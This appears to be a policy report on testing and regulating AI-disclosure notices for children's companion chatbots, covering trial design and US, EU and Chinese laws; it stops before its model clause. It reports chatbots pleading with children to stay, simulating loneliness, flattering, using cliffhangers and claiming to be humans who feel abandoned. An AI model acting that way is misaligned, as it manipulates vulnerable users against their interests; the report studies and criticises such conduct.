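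Questionnaires for children are easy to get wrong. Van Straten and colleagues used bars of increasing height as the answer options because smiley faces make some answers look nicer than others. They also note that children's ratings of robots often cluster near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to detect a difference. Trust is the hardest to interpret, since some children in Ozturk and colleagues' study trusted chatbots designed to give wrong answers.

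Researchers can test the statement by planting errors in what the AI says. For example, teachers at the toy summer school could have the toys get details of a story wrong, such as saying that a caterpillar ate five apples instead of three, and the children could check the book. A good statement would make children doubt the wrong answers but not the right ones. Researchers should use harmless errors and correct them afterwards.

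Behaviour needs measuring because it may not follow from beliefs. In the red panda study, Kim and colleagues found no link between how much mind a child attributed to the chatbot and how many turns the conversation lasted, though they caution against relying on such null results from a small sample. To measure attachment through behaviour, Kirk and colleagues told participants at the very end of the study that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once.

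### Follow children for weeks, and watch for harm

Researchers should repeat the same measures after at least four weeks of ordinary use, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect of their disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. Their participants also had to exchange a minimum number of messages, so the experiment couldn't show whether the disclosure would make people leave. With a companion app, leaving could be the biggest effect. Researchers should ask children who stop where they went, because some may have moved to an app that promises to love them.

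Vulnerable children need their own analysis. The 2020 robot study left three autistic children out of its main results, on the grounds that autism can affect both friendship and anthropomorphism. That may be reasonable in a laboratory study, but autistic, anxious and lonely children will all use the finished product. If a statement helps most children slightly but hurts these, an average can hide the harm. If one child in five belongs to such a group, a trial that needs 134 of them for each version would have to enrol 670 children per version at random, so recruiting them directly is far cheaper.

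Watching for distress means asking children about their mood before the conversation, after it and again the next day, with a clinician on call and an independent person who can halt the trial. A comparison group is essential here too, because people who depend on an AI are often unhappy anyway. *From Reliance to Overreliance* reports 25 instances of emotional dependence on AI occurring together with relational harm, and in 10 of them the harms included negative emotions. Even if none of 430 children has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, or one child in 140, so the company has to keep watching after launch.

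### How many children a trial needs

The required number depends on the size of the effect compared with how much children vary. Researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. They usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of children needed in each group is then roughly 15.7 divided by the square of the standardised difference. (The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%.)

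In the 2020 robot study, the difference in trust was 0.44 points, or 0.58 standard deviations (0.44 divided by a combined standard deviation of 0.76). A trial needs about 47 children per group to detect a difference of that size. The difference in closeness was 0.14 points, or 0.19 standard deviations (0.14 divided by 0.73). Detecting that takes about 430 children per group, and the study had 72 per group.

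| True difference, in standard deviations | Children needed per group | Chance of detecting it with 72 per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.58 (trust in the 2020 study) | 47 | 93% |
| 0.50 (what the researchers planned for) | 64 | 85% |
| 0.34 (a quarter of a point of closeness) | 134 | 54% |
| 0.19 (closeness in the 2020 study) | 430 | 21% |

If the explanations lowered closeness by 0.14 points, a study of this size would miss the drop about four times out of five. The researchers did nothing wrong, as they had planned for a medium-sized effect and recruited more children than that required. But "no significant difference in closeness" was the likely result whether or not a small drop existed. The same caution applies to *The wizard and I*, which divided its 168 children among four conditions.

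A company should base its target on the smallest difference that would matter to a child rather than adopt 430, because 0.19 is an uncertain estimate from 144 children. If that difference is a quarter of a point of closeness, the company needs about 134 children per group, roughly as many as *Transparent robots* had if its 276 children were split evenly. It should also recruit extra children to cover those likely to drop out before the follow-up.

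A trial with 30 children per group would miss a difference of half a standard deviation about half the time, so a company that hopes to find nothing has a reason to keep its trials small. It could accurately report no evidence that its statement upsets children, or that its affectionate character makes them more attached, but either result would be nearly worthless as evidence that the effect is absent.

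Showing that an effect is negligible takes a different test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr decided in advance that a difference of less than 3.7 points in either direction would count as negligible. The AI label's estimated effect was 0.06 points, with a plausible range from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole range fell inside the limits, so they could conclude that the effect was negligible. Suppose the robot researchers had set a limit of 0.2 points for closeness. Calculated in the same way, their range runs from a drop of 0.34 to a rise of 0.06. It includes zero but also extends past the limit, so the study could not have shown either that closeness fell or that any change was negligible.

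### Set the pass mark first

The company should publish its pass marks before it collects any data, or it will be tempted to call whatever it finds a success. No research dictates the numbers. For 9-year-olds, a demanding but realistic set might be:

- At least 80% can explain the statement and answer the cupboard question correctly.
- At least half mention it unprompted after 20 minutes, when asked what the agent is.
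- Children accept clearly fewer planted errors than the comparison group, and about as many correct answers.
- Children leave sooner after saying goodbye, or check more doubtful answers with an adult.
- Any rise in distress is smaller than a limit set in advance, both overall and among vulnerable children.

If the statement fails on the first mark, the company should reword it. If it fails on the second, the company should change when the statement is made or who makes it. If children understand and remember the statement but still stay after saying goodbye and believe the wrong answers, rewording is unlikely to help. The company then has to change the agent, for instance by having it end the conversation when the child says goodbye. If the statement fails the test for distress, the company should withdraw it, even if it passed every other test.

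## What the law requires now

A company may have to display a reminder that its chatbot is not a person, even if its tests show that the reminder upsets lonely children. New York has required reminders for users of every age since November 2025, and other states have passed similar laws. In 2026, lawmakers also began to regulate what a chatbot may say to a child between reminders. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states that year.

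### The first laws, in New York and California

New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users clearly, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must give this notice at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Users cannot sue over violations. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

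A company can comply with this timing and still rarely remind a child that the AI is not a person. If a boy opens an app at breakfast, on the bus and at bedtime, the company has to give him the opening notice only at breakfast. If he never talks for three hours at a stretch, the company never has to remind him. The duty is the same for a 6-year-old as for a 40-year-old, and the company does not have to use words a child would understand.

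The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers only companion chatbots and exempts customer service bots, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A plush toy that remembers a child from one day to the next fits none of these exemptions, so it probably counts as a companion chatbot.

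SB 243 has one rule for users in general and another for minors. The general rule requires a notice only if a "reasonable person" would be misled into believing that the chatbot is human. Few adults make that mistake with a text chatbot, so many products may not need the notice. The general rule also doesn't require a notice when a 5-year-old would make the mistake but a reasonable person would not.

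Under SB 243, a company that knows a user is a minor must always disclose that the user is dealing with AI. At least every three hours of continuing conversation, it must also remind the child to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. But the law does not require the company to find out how old its users are, so a company that never asks may never have to give these reminders. The company must also tell every user, somewhere in the app, that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

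Californians harmed by a violation of the state's AI companion law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* contrasts this with New York's law, which only the attorney general can enforce. Neither of these first laws stops a chatbot from telling a child that it has feelings.

### California's second law

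Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces part of SB 243, on 10 September 2026. Its short title is "Adam's Law", apparently after Adam Raine, a California teenager who had been talking to ChatGPT before his suicide at 16. His parents also campaigned for New York's second law, according to *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026).

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) deletes everything SB 243 required for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion has no delayed start, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027, as most California laws do the year after they are signed. The replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. In between, California would appear to require no AI notice for minors except the one that applies when a reasonable person would be misled. This law would not stop a company from switching off its reminders for those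 six months, though doing so would be unwise.

From July 2027, a company that lets children use a companion chatbot must tell them they are dealing with AI, in language and a format that suit a child, and reinforce the notice "periodically" during extended interactions. The law doesn't define "periodically" or "extended". Disclosures must also be "reasonably calculated to be noticed and understood by a child". That is a much better standard than "clear and conspicuous", because a notice that is clear to adults could still fail it.

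Other parts of the law suggest an upper limit on the time between reminders. By default, a child can spend no more than one hour per session and two hours a day across all of the company's companion chatbots. For a child on the default settings to get any reminder, "periodically" has to mean more often than once an hour.

The default settings also switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, although 16- and 17-year-olds can reopen a stored conversation if the company does not use it to build a lasting profile of them. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change the defaults.

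The company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. It must also take such measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest, claiming to understand the child through a special relationship, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or praising the child far more than is warranted. In the earlier example of the girl who ate lunch alone, the reply "I get you, and I'll always be here for you" would probably break at least one of these rules.

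SB 1119 does not require a capacity disclosure, because a company can stop its chatbot from claiming feelings without making it deny them. The robot Nao never claimed to have feelings, but children who heard no explanation still tended to think it had a mind. If a chatbot says nothing about whether it has feelings, many children will therefore keep the beliefs they already had.

SB 1119 also requires a company to clearly label any advertising it shows to a child, and bars it from using personal information from the conversation to target the child. The company may still choose advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location and device, and on any interest in products the child has expressed during the session. It does not have to tell the child that it earns more when she stays longer.

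By 1 January 2028, and every two years after that, the company must test its interface with representative groups of children and parents to check that people can find and use the safety features. This roughly covers noticing and understanding, the first two of the seven steps from a statement to less harm. A company could pass without measuring whether its notice makes any child less attached to the chatbot, or less trusting of a wrong answer.

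Independent auditors will have to describe any tests a company ran to see whether its protections work. The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, and products launched after that must be audited before launch. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which probably includes most start-ups that make companion apps.

A company can avoid checking ages by giving every user the children's version. It can also exclude children, but then it has to publish how it checks ages. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children and parents can sue too, but only for actual harm. Emotional harm has to amount to "serious emotional distress", and a child who has only become very fond of a chatbot will not be able to show that.

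### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York kept its 2025 notice and added a ban on certain chatbot behaviour with minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), on 28 October 2026. Its text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, as do *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) and *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) mentions one news report that gave 1 June 2027 instead, and a memo attached to the governor's approval that might change the date. Companies should prepare for January and watch for an amendment.

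The law lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Six of them concern the impression that a child is talking to someone:

- suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
- presenting what it says as its own opinion, or making emotional appeals
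- flattering the user
- raising the user's emotions without being asked
- using personal matters that the user told it more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session

The other six include encouraging self-harm or secrecy, sexually explicit material, and deceiving minors about the chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". The attorney general can add features by regulation.

Read literally, the first item could affect a lot of harmless play. A chatbot that speaks as an otter with a riverbank home suggests that it is a fictional character who is alive, while one that only narrates a story about a lonely otter suggests no such thing about itself.

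The ban covers far more products than California's laws. It applies to any generative AI that responds to a user in an ongoing conversation, which can include general assistants as well as companion apps. A homework helper is exempt only if it cannot talk about anything else. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says companies may have to restrict tutoring tools (Brinsa, 2026, *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*).

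Adults are affected too, because a company may offer the listed features only to users it has checked and found not to be minors. The company can accept a user's statement that they are under 18, but not a statement that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way of checking age, including one that does not rely on a government identity document or that keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information after the check.

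New York treats an output as deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". In California, SB 243's general notice depends on what would mislead a reasonable person, and SB 1119 judges psychological harm by its effect on "a reasonable child". A notice that the brightest 12-year-olds understand could therefore satisfy California's standard but not New York's.

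The Future of Privacy Forum, a research organisation, has raised several doubts about the law's wording, Brinsa reports. If a child confides something and the chatbot replies "I'm proud of you for telling me that", the reply might count as encouragement or as unlawful flattery. If a child mentions a peanut allergy one day and asks about a chocolate bar the next, the chatbot may not be allowed to use the earlier message to warn the child. It is also unclear whether a single unexpected reply would violate the law, since the definition covers behaviour "at any point" in an interaction. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce the law.

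### The twelve state laws

By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve require a clear disclosure that the user is dealing with AI, although California's requirement applies to the general public only if the chatbot would mislead someone. All twelve also require a plan for responding to users who mention suicide or self-harm. SB 1119 and New York's ban came later but added no states to the list.

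Washington's law is the strictest about identity. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), companies must notify users that the chatbot is artificial and not human at the start and every three hours, or every hour if they know the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed at minors. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human to a user of any age, including when someone asks, and from otherwise contradicting the notice. Several other states forbid the claim only when the user is a minor. A chatbot that says "I'm sad that you're going" might not contradict Washington's notice, because it isn't claiming to be human.

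Washington also restricts the use of what it calls manipulative engagement techniques on minors. The version of the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) that the House passed, before the Senate amended it, lists eight. One is simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, cut down their use or delete an account. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* confirms that the final law restricts such techniques and lets individuals sue. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns businesses that complying with SB 243 will not be enough in Washington or Oregon.

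Tobey and colleagues report that some laws require a notice only at the start, while others require repeated or permanent ones, but they do not list the reminder intervals for each state. In the table, "standard protections" are the measures they found in most of the laws for minors: blocking sexual content, preventing manipulation and emotional dependency, and giving parents controls. The details vary by state.

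| State | In force | When the notice is due | What else the law does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | November 2025; ban from January 2027 | Everyone: at the start (once a day is enough), then every 3 hours | Bans 12 features for minors and for users of unchecked age |
| California | January 2026; new duties from July 2027 | Everyone: if a reasonable person would be misled. Minors: every 3 hours in 2026, "periodically" from July 2027 | From July 2027, restricts claims of emotion, romance and special understanding; limits memory and time |
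| Washington | January 2027 | Everyone: at the start, then every 3 hours. Minors: every hour | Restricts claims to be human, for all ages; restricts manipulation of minors |
| Oregon | January 2027 | Everyone; timing set by the statute | Standard protections; extra help for users who keep mentioning suicide |
| Hawaii | Already in force | Everyone; timing set by the statute | Standard protections; no exemption for business chatbots |
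| Colorado | 2027 | Everyone; timing set by the statute | Standard protections; companies must estimate age; restricts posing as a doctor, dietitian or lawyer |
| Georgia | 2027 | Everyone; timing set by the statute | Standard protections; companies must estimate age where sexual content is a risk |
| Connecticut | 2027 | Everyone; timing set by the statute | Bans offering minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in listed harmful interactions |
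| Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska | 2027 | Everyone; timing set by the statute | Standard protections; cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
| Rhode Island | 2027 | Everyone; timing set by the statute | No extra duties for minors |

Connecticut bars a company from offering a chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot was capable of giving a harmful reply. In most other states, a company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures to prevent such a reply. Connecticut's rule could be very demanding, because users can get any language model to say many things it was not meant to say.

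On 11 August 2026, Colorado's attorney general published draft rules that may determine how strictly the state enforces its law. Companies there should not base their final notices on the statute alone.

### One conversation under three laws

Suppose it is August 2027, and the 10-year-old who draws comics with an AI otter has been talking to it for 50 minutes. The company knows her age, and her parents have not changed any settings. The table gives only the most natural reading of each text, because no court has interpreted these provisions and the Washington column relies partly on the House version.

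| What happens | California | New York | Washington |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She gets an opening notice | Required, in language for a child | Required once a day | Required |
| She gets a reminder within the 50 minutes | Depends on what "periodically" means | Not required | Not required |
| The otter calls a sponsor's pens its favourites | Needs an advertising label | Probably unlawful, as a personal opinion | No specific rule |
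| It asks about a quarrel she described last week | Memory is off by default | Unlawful | No specific rule |
| It says it will be lonely without her | Company must take reasonable measures against it | Unlawful | Company must take reasonable measures against it |
| It says the dragon's egg is about to hatch | Restricted if it discourages a break | Unclear | Restricted if it discourages a break |

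The three laws most clearly cover appeals to loneliness and least clearly cover appeals to curiosity, such as the egg. Yet in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, curiosity delayed adults' goodbyes much longer than pleading did. A company could follow all three laws' rules on emotion and still use cliffhangers to keep children talking at bedtime.

None of the three requires the company to tell the girl why it wants her to stay. She would learn from California's label that somebody paid for the pens to appear, but the egg would have no label because it isn't an advertisement.

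### Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of these state laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the best-known proposal, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban AI companions for minors. At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes after that, all chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human. These reminders would be six times as frequent as New York's, but no trial supports either interval.

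A year later, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, and President Trump had warned the states not to regulate it either. A federal law that overrides state rules could remove some of the duties above, so the 2027 dates are not certain.

### Europe and other countries

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the time of their first interaction. The requirement doesn't apply when this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant person in the circumstances. This exception resembles SB 243's test and has the same weakness, since what is obvious to an observant adult may not be obvious to a child.

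The Act's introductory notes partly address this by asking companies to consider people who are vulnerable because of their age, if the system is meant for them. Article 50 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to mark the content they generate as artificial, but it did not propose delaying the duty to tell people they are talking to AI. Companies that breach Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. The article doesn't require reminders or a statement that the AI has no feelings.

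A separate article of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI that exploits age-related vulnerabilities to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that manipulates a lonely child might break that rule even if it is clearly labelled as an AI, but a regulator would have to prove that the manipulation caused significant harm or was likely to.

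China has gone further in regulating human-like AI as a category. Draft rules from its internet regulator, published in December 2025, would make companies tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person. Pop-up reminders would appear at first use, at a new login and when a user shows signs of depending too much on the AI. After two hours of continuous use, users would also get a suggestion to take a break. The draft therefore ties some reminders to the user's behavior, while the American laws base them on time. It would also require a guardian's consent before a company offers a child emotional companionship. These were proposals, so anyone launching a product in China should check the final wording.

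Australia, Britain and Brazil have approached the problem mainly through general rules on children's safety online:

- Australia's online safety codes, which cover AI companions from March 2026, aim to keep children from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm, including by checking ages. In October 2025 the regulator also ordered four companion companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protect children.
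- Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers some chatbots, for instance where users can share the characters they create. Its duties concern illegal and harmful content.
- Brazil's child protection law for digital services, passed in 2025, applies to products that children are likely to use. It includes rules on age checks, parental supervision and advertising based on profiles of children.

These three sets of rules address what a child might see or what a company might do with the child's data. A company could follow the rules described here and still have a character tell a 9-year-old that it misses her.

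### Enforcement and lawsuits

Governments have so far relied mostly on older, more general laws. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. The outcome could matter more to companies than any single notice requirement, because consumer protection laws already apply to chatbots and do not depend on a three-hour timer. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether a notice satisfied one of the new chatbot laws.

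Those laws do not appear to have faced a constitutional challenge either, but two cases about social media are worth following. On 13 November 2026, the technology trade group NetChoice sued to stop a New York law that requires social media services to display mental health warnings written by the state. It argues that the government cannot make companies spread its message (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). A court has already blocked a similar measure in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*).

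A notice that a chatbot is not human should be easier to defend because it states an undisputed fact. A notice that companions are addictive or make children lonelier would be closer to the disputed warnings, and the evidence for those claims is weaker.

NetChoice has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive social media feeds for minors (Dickerson, 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). The state's chatbot ban uses the Act's age-check methods. If a court strikes those methods down, the ban has fallback rules, but a challenger could attack them on the same grounds. Tech:NYC has said that the ban's vague language raises free speech concerns, and a company facing a $25,000 penalty for one flattering sentence would have good reason to ask a court to define the term.

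## What regulation should require

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that other states could use California's and New York's laws as models when their legislatures reconvene in 2027. Lawmakers can choose from five kinds of rule. Many companies will comply in the cheapest way the wording allows, so lawmakers should ask how much the cheapest way of complying would protect a child.

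### Five kinds of rule

| Rule | Main harm it addresses | What has to go right | How a company could comply and protect nobody |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-time identity notice | Mistaking the agent for a human | The child notices, understands, believes and remembers it | Show it once, among the sign-up screens |
| Timed reminders | Emotional dependence | The child is still talking when one appears, and then feels or acts differently | Count every short session separately, so that no reminder falls due |
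| Ban on claiming to be human or to have feelings | Mistaking the agent for a human; dependence | The company can control what the agent says | Replace "I'm sad" with "Leaving already?" |
| Limits on memory, flattery and pressure to stay | Dependence, confiding, commercial persuasion | The company can control how the agent behaves | Replace pleading with cliffhangers |
| Keeping minors off companion chatbots | All five harms, on those products | The age check works, and children don't go somewhere worse | Use a weak check and give the adult version to any child who passes it |

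Nearly every step by which the notice and the reminders could reduce harm depends on the child, starting with noticing the statement. The other three rules work even if the child never notices or remembers anything.

### What notices can do

Most state bills on companion chatbots rely heavily on notices. Oduro thinks this is a mistake because most users already know they are talking to an AI. Oduro wants states to limit how chatbots behave with users of every age, for instance by requiring them to become less intense as a conversation goes on.

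A single notice costs almost nothing and may still teach young children something, so the law should require one even if it helps only a few of them. But it could do harm if companies can use it as an excuse. The Business Council, New York's business lobby, opposed an early version of the state's ban in a memo titled *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It complained that a chatbot could disclose that it is an AI at every interaction and still break the law, and argued that accepting disclosure as a defence "would not weaken child safety".

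The evidence suggests that a notice would excuse the company without helping users. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, adults who knew they were talking to an AI still stayed longer when it pressed them to. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, similarly concluded that chatbots' design misleadingly makes them seem human despite reminders that they are not real. The California Assembly's privacy committee (2026) quotes this in its analysis of SB 1119.

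Timed reminders have greater drawbacks than a single notice, because they interrupt everybody and may distress lonely users. No trial shows that they reduce dependence, and the laws make such a trial harder to run. A company in New York can't lawfully leave some users without reminders to see whether they do better or worse. Lawmakers who require reminders should therefore let a regulator exempt companies that take part in an approved trial. TechNet, a technology trade group, fairly objected that California was writing a second law with no evidence on whether the first one worked, but waiting only helps if somebody is collecting that evidence.

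Penalties can also distort how often companies show reminders. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned that under a draft of SB 1119, each missed "periodic" notice would be a separate violation. A company worried about penalties will probably show too many notices, and children will learn to dismiss them.

### Limits on what the agent says and does

Common Sense Media and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, helped write the bill that became the state's ban. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* argues that chatbots simulate intimacy by mirroring emotions, constantly validating users and always being available. It also defends covering general chatbots, arguing that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal matters are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. It cites no study for that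 claim, but the claim is plausible.

James said there was "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots expose children to inappropriate and dangerous content, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Such evidence supports the law's bans on sexual and self-harm material more than it supports the limits on friendliness.

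The evidence for those limits varies by feature. It is best for limiting pressure to stay, which a randomised experiment showed works on adults. Users also lose nothing of value if that pressure stops. For flattery, the committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than humans did. A single conversation with a flattering AI made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. People also trust a flattering AI more and want to use it again, so companies have a reason to keep the flattery.

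Some of the evidence that chatbots claim to be human or to have feelings comes from parents, who told a group of 42 state attorneys general that chatbots had claimed to be real humans who felt abandoned, to get children to spend more time with them. These are reports of individual cases, so they can't show how common the practice is. A ban on such claims would at least stop a chatbot from contradicting its own notice that it is not a person.

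Limits on memory have the weakest support. No trial appears to have varied a chatbot's memory and measured how attached children became, and the Business Council has reason to call New York's 12-hour limit arbitrary. California handles one drawback of these limits better. GovBuddy's text of SB 1119 excludes information needed for the child's safety from its definition of memory, so a chatbot there could still remember a peanut allergy.

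New York's lawmakers dropped one of the provisions the council criticised, a ban on chatbots saying "I", "my" or "me", even in a sentence like "I found three options for you". Nobody has tested whether the word "I" on its own makes children more attached, so there is little evidence that the ban would have protected them. But the New York State Senate's final text still bans outputs framed as personal opinions. That may cover another of the council's examples, a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer". Gluck told Levy that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

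Cliffhangers are harder to regulate, because most good stories have them. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked California to prohibit unpredictable rewards meant to keep a child engaged. That could cover a game that gives surprise prizes for chatting, but probably not a story that makes a child wait until the next chapter for a dragon's egg to hatch.

### Keeping minors off companion chatbots

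James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, has said that no one under 18 should use "unsafe" AI companions, which leaves room for safe ones. The GUARD Act as introduced makes no exception for safe companions. In 2025 California's governor rejected a less sweeping bill, which would have allowed companions for minors only if they were not foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. He said it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban".

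Many children under 13 use chatbots despite age limits. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, explains that US law has long required websites to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Many companies avoid this requirement by barring these children from having accounts. A child who gives a false age to get an account then uses the adult product, without any of the protections for children.

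A ban that worked would also take away support that some young people value. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* cites a Stanford study in which 3% of young adults using a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily stopping suicidal thoughts. These users were adults, and their belief doesn't show what would have happened without the chatbot. But if some of them were right, a ban could lead to some deaths as well as prevent others. Frei and Sparzynski treat blanket bans as a last resort because such bans remove every benefit. The committee also quotes researchers who found that companion chatbots often complement human relationships rather than replace them.

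These concerns are much weaker as objections to limits on an AI's behaviour. A ban could deprive a lonely 15-year-old of an AI that listens to him, but he loses nothing worth having if the AI is only forbidden to beg him to stay.

### Age checks and free speech

To apply a rule only to children, a company must determine who is a child. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns in *The GUARD Act Isn’t Targeting Dangerous AI* (2026) of an internet that works only for people willing to prove their age with an ID or another invasive check. In a letter to a Senate committee, EFF (2026) pointed to a data breach at the chat service Discord and the hacking of an age-verification company. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* adds that people could no longer use chatbots anonymously. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should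 (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, would rely on transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards instead.

Some privacy groups support regulating how chatbots behave. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) endorsed a federal bill that would ban manipulative, engagement-maximising features and the profiling of minors. Oakland Privacy asked California to extend SB 1119's protections to users of all ages, which would make age checks unnecessary.

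Applying a rule to all users works well when the rule takes nothing useful from adults. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot to make them feel guilty for leaving, so a law can ban this for everyone. But adults may want romance, strong opinions or a long memory from a chatbot, and a law that restricts these only for minors needs a way to tell who is an adult.

California's method is less intrusive than showing an ID to every app. The device's operating system will collect the user's age at set-up and send each app only an age bracket (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). This leaves open how to check ages for chatbots in a web browser, where companies may have to use methods such as facial age estimation.

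Restricting what a chatbot says also raises free speech objections. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that a ban on "excessive" flattery was too vague to follow and might violate the First Amendment. The committee's staff replied, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that an AI has no speech rights of its own and that the government may stop one that is "operating on its own". In the Setzer case, the judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defence at an early stage, and because the case was settled, no higher court will review that decision.

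Sunstein acknowledges that his argument is limited because restricting an AI's speech can violate people's rights. The committee quotes other scholars who think that an AI's output may carry people's ideas if they have carefully shaped it to express their own views. A character whose personality a team of writers has developed in detail is closer to that case than a general assistant is. A ban on pressuring users who want to leave is probably easier to defend than a ban on flattery, because it concerns a specific act and leaves the character free to express any idea.

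### Whose understanding counts

A law can judge a notice by what a reasonable adult, a typical child or the most credulous child would understand. The adult standard fails the youngest children because it doesn't consider what they understand. New York's standard, which includes "credulous and unthinking minors", works reasonably well for a ban, since a company can always stop its chatbot from claiming to be alive. It would work badly as a test for notices because, whatever a notice says, some 4-year-old will misunderstand it.

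A typical child is the best of the three standards for notices, but the law has to say how old that child is. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that SB 1119's reference to psychological harm to "a reasonable child" is nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in development and resilience. Notices have the same problem. California's age signal puts everyone under 13 into one bracket, so an app can't use it to tell a 4-year-old from a 12-year-old. A better standard is the youngest age group for which the company offers the product. If it sells a toy for ages 3 and up, the notice has to work for 3-year-olds.

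### A clock or an event

A regulator can easily check whether a reminder appears every three hours, but that timing is unrelated to what the child is doing. Emotional conversations seem a more sensible trigger, but detecting them requires a company to analyse what children write about their feelings. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that rules on suicidal thoughts may similarly lead companies to process and keep sensitive information about mental health. Collecting this information may be justified to direct a child to a helpline, but it is harder to justify if the company only uses it to display "I am an AI". Researchers also disagree about whether that reminder helps or hurts during an emotional conversation.

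Other events can trigger disclosure without such monitoring. Utah requires certain chatbots to disclose that they are AI before the user starts and whenever the user asks. A law could also require disclosure just before a chatbot offers to sell something. In a painful conversation, the law should require the chatbot to offer human help, but leave any reminder that it is an AI optional until somebody has tested such reminders in that setting.

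### Showing the notice or showing that it works

Requiring companies to display a notice is cheap for them and easy to enforce, but they can comply without caring whether children understand it. Requiring them to show that children understand would change that, if the law also rules out easy ways to meet the requirement.

Suppose a statement passes when at least 40 of 50 children can explain it in their own words. A statement that 90% of children that age understand will pass 99% of the time, while one that only 70% understand has about an 8% chance of passing. But if a company can run the test ten times and report only the best result, the weaker statement's chance rises to 56%. The law must therefore require the company to register each test in advance and publish all the results. An independent tester should choose the children, because otherwise the company could pick the brightest.

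Such tests cost money, and the American Innovators Network objected that SB 1119's assessments and audits already burden start-ups disproportionately. A regulator could address this by testing a few standard statements itself and letting small companies use them. But a company can pass the test without making any child less dependent, so a company that passes should always remain responsible for how its agent behaves.

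### A model clause

A short clause that follows from these choices might read:

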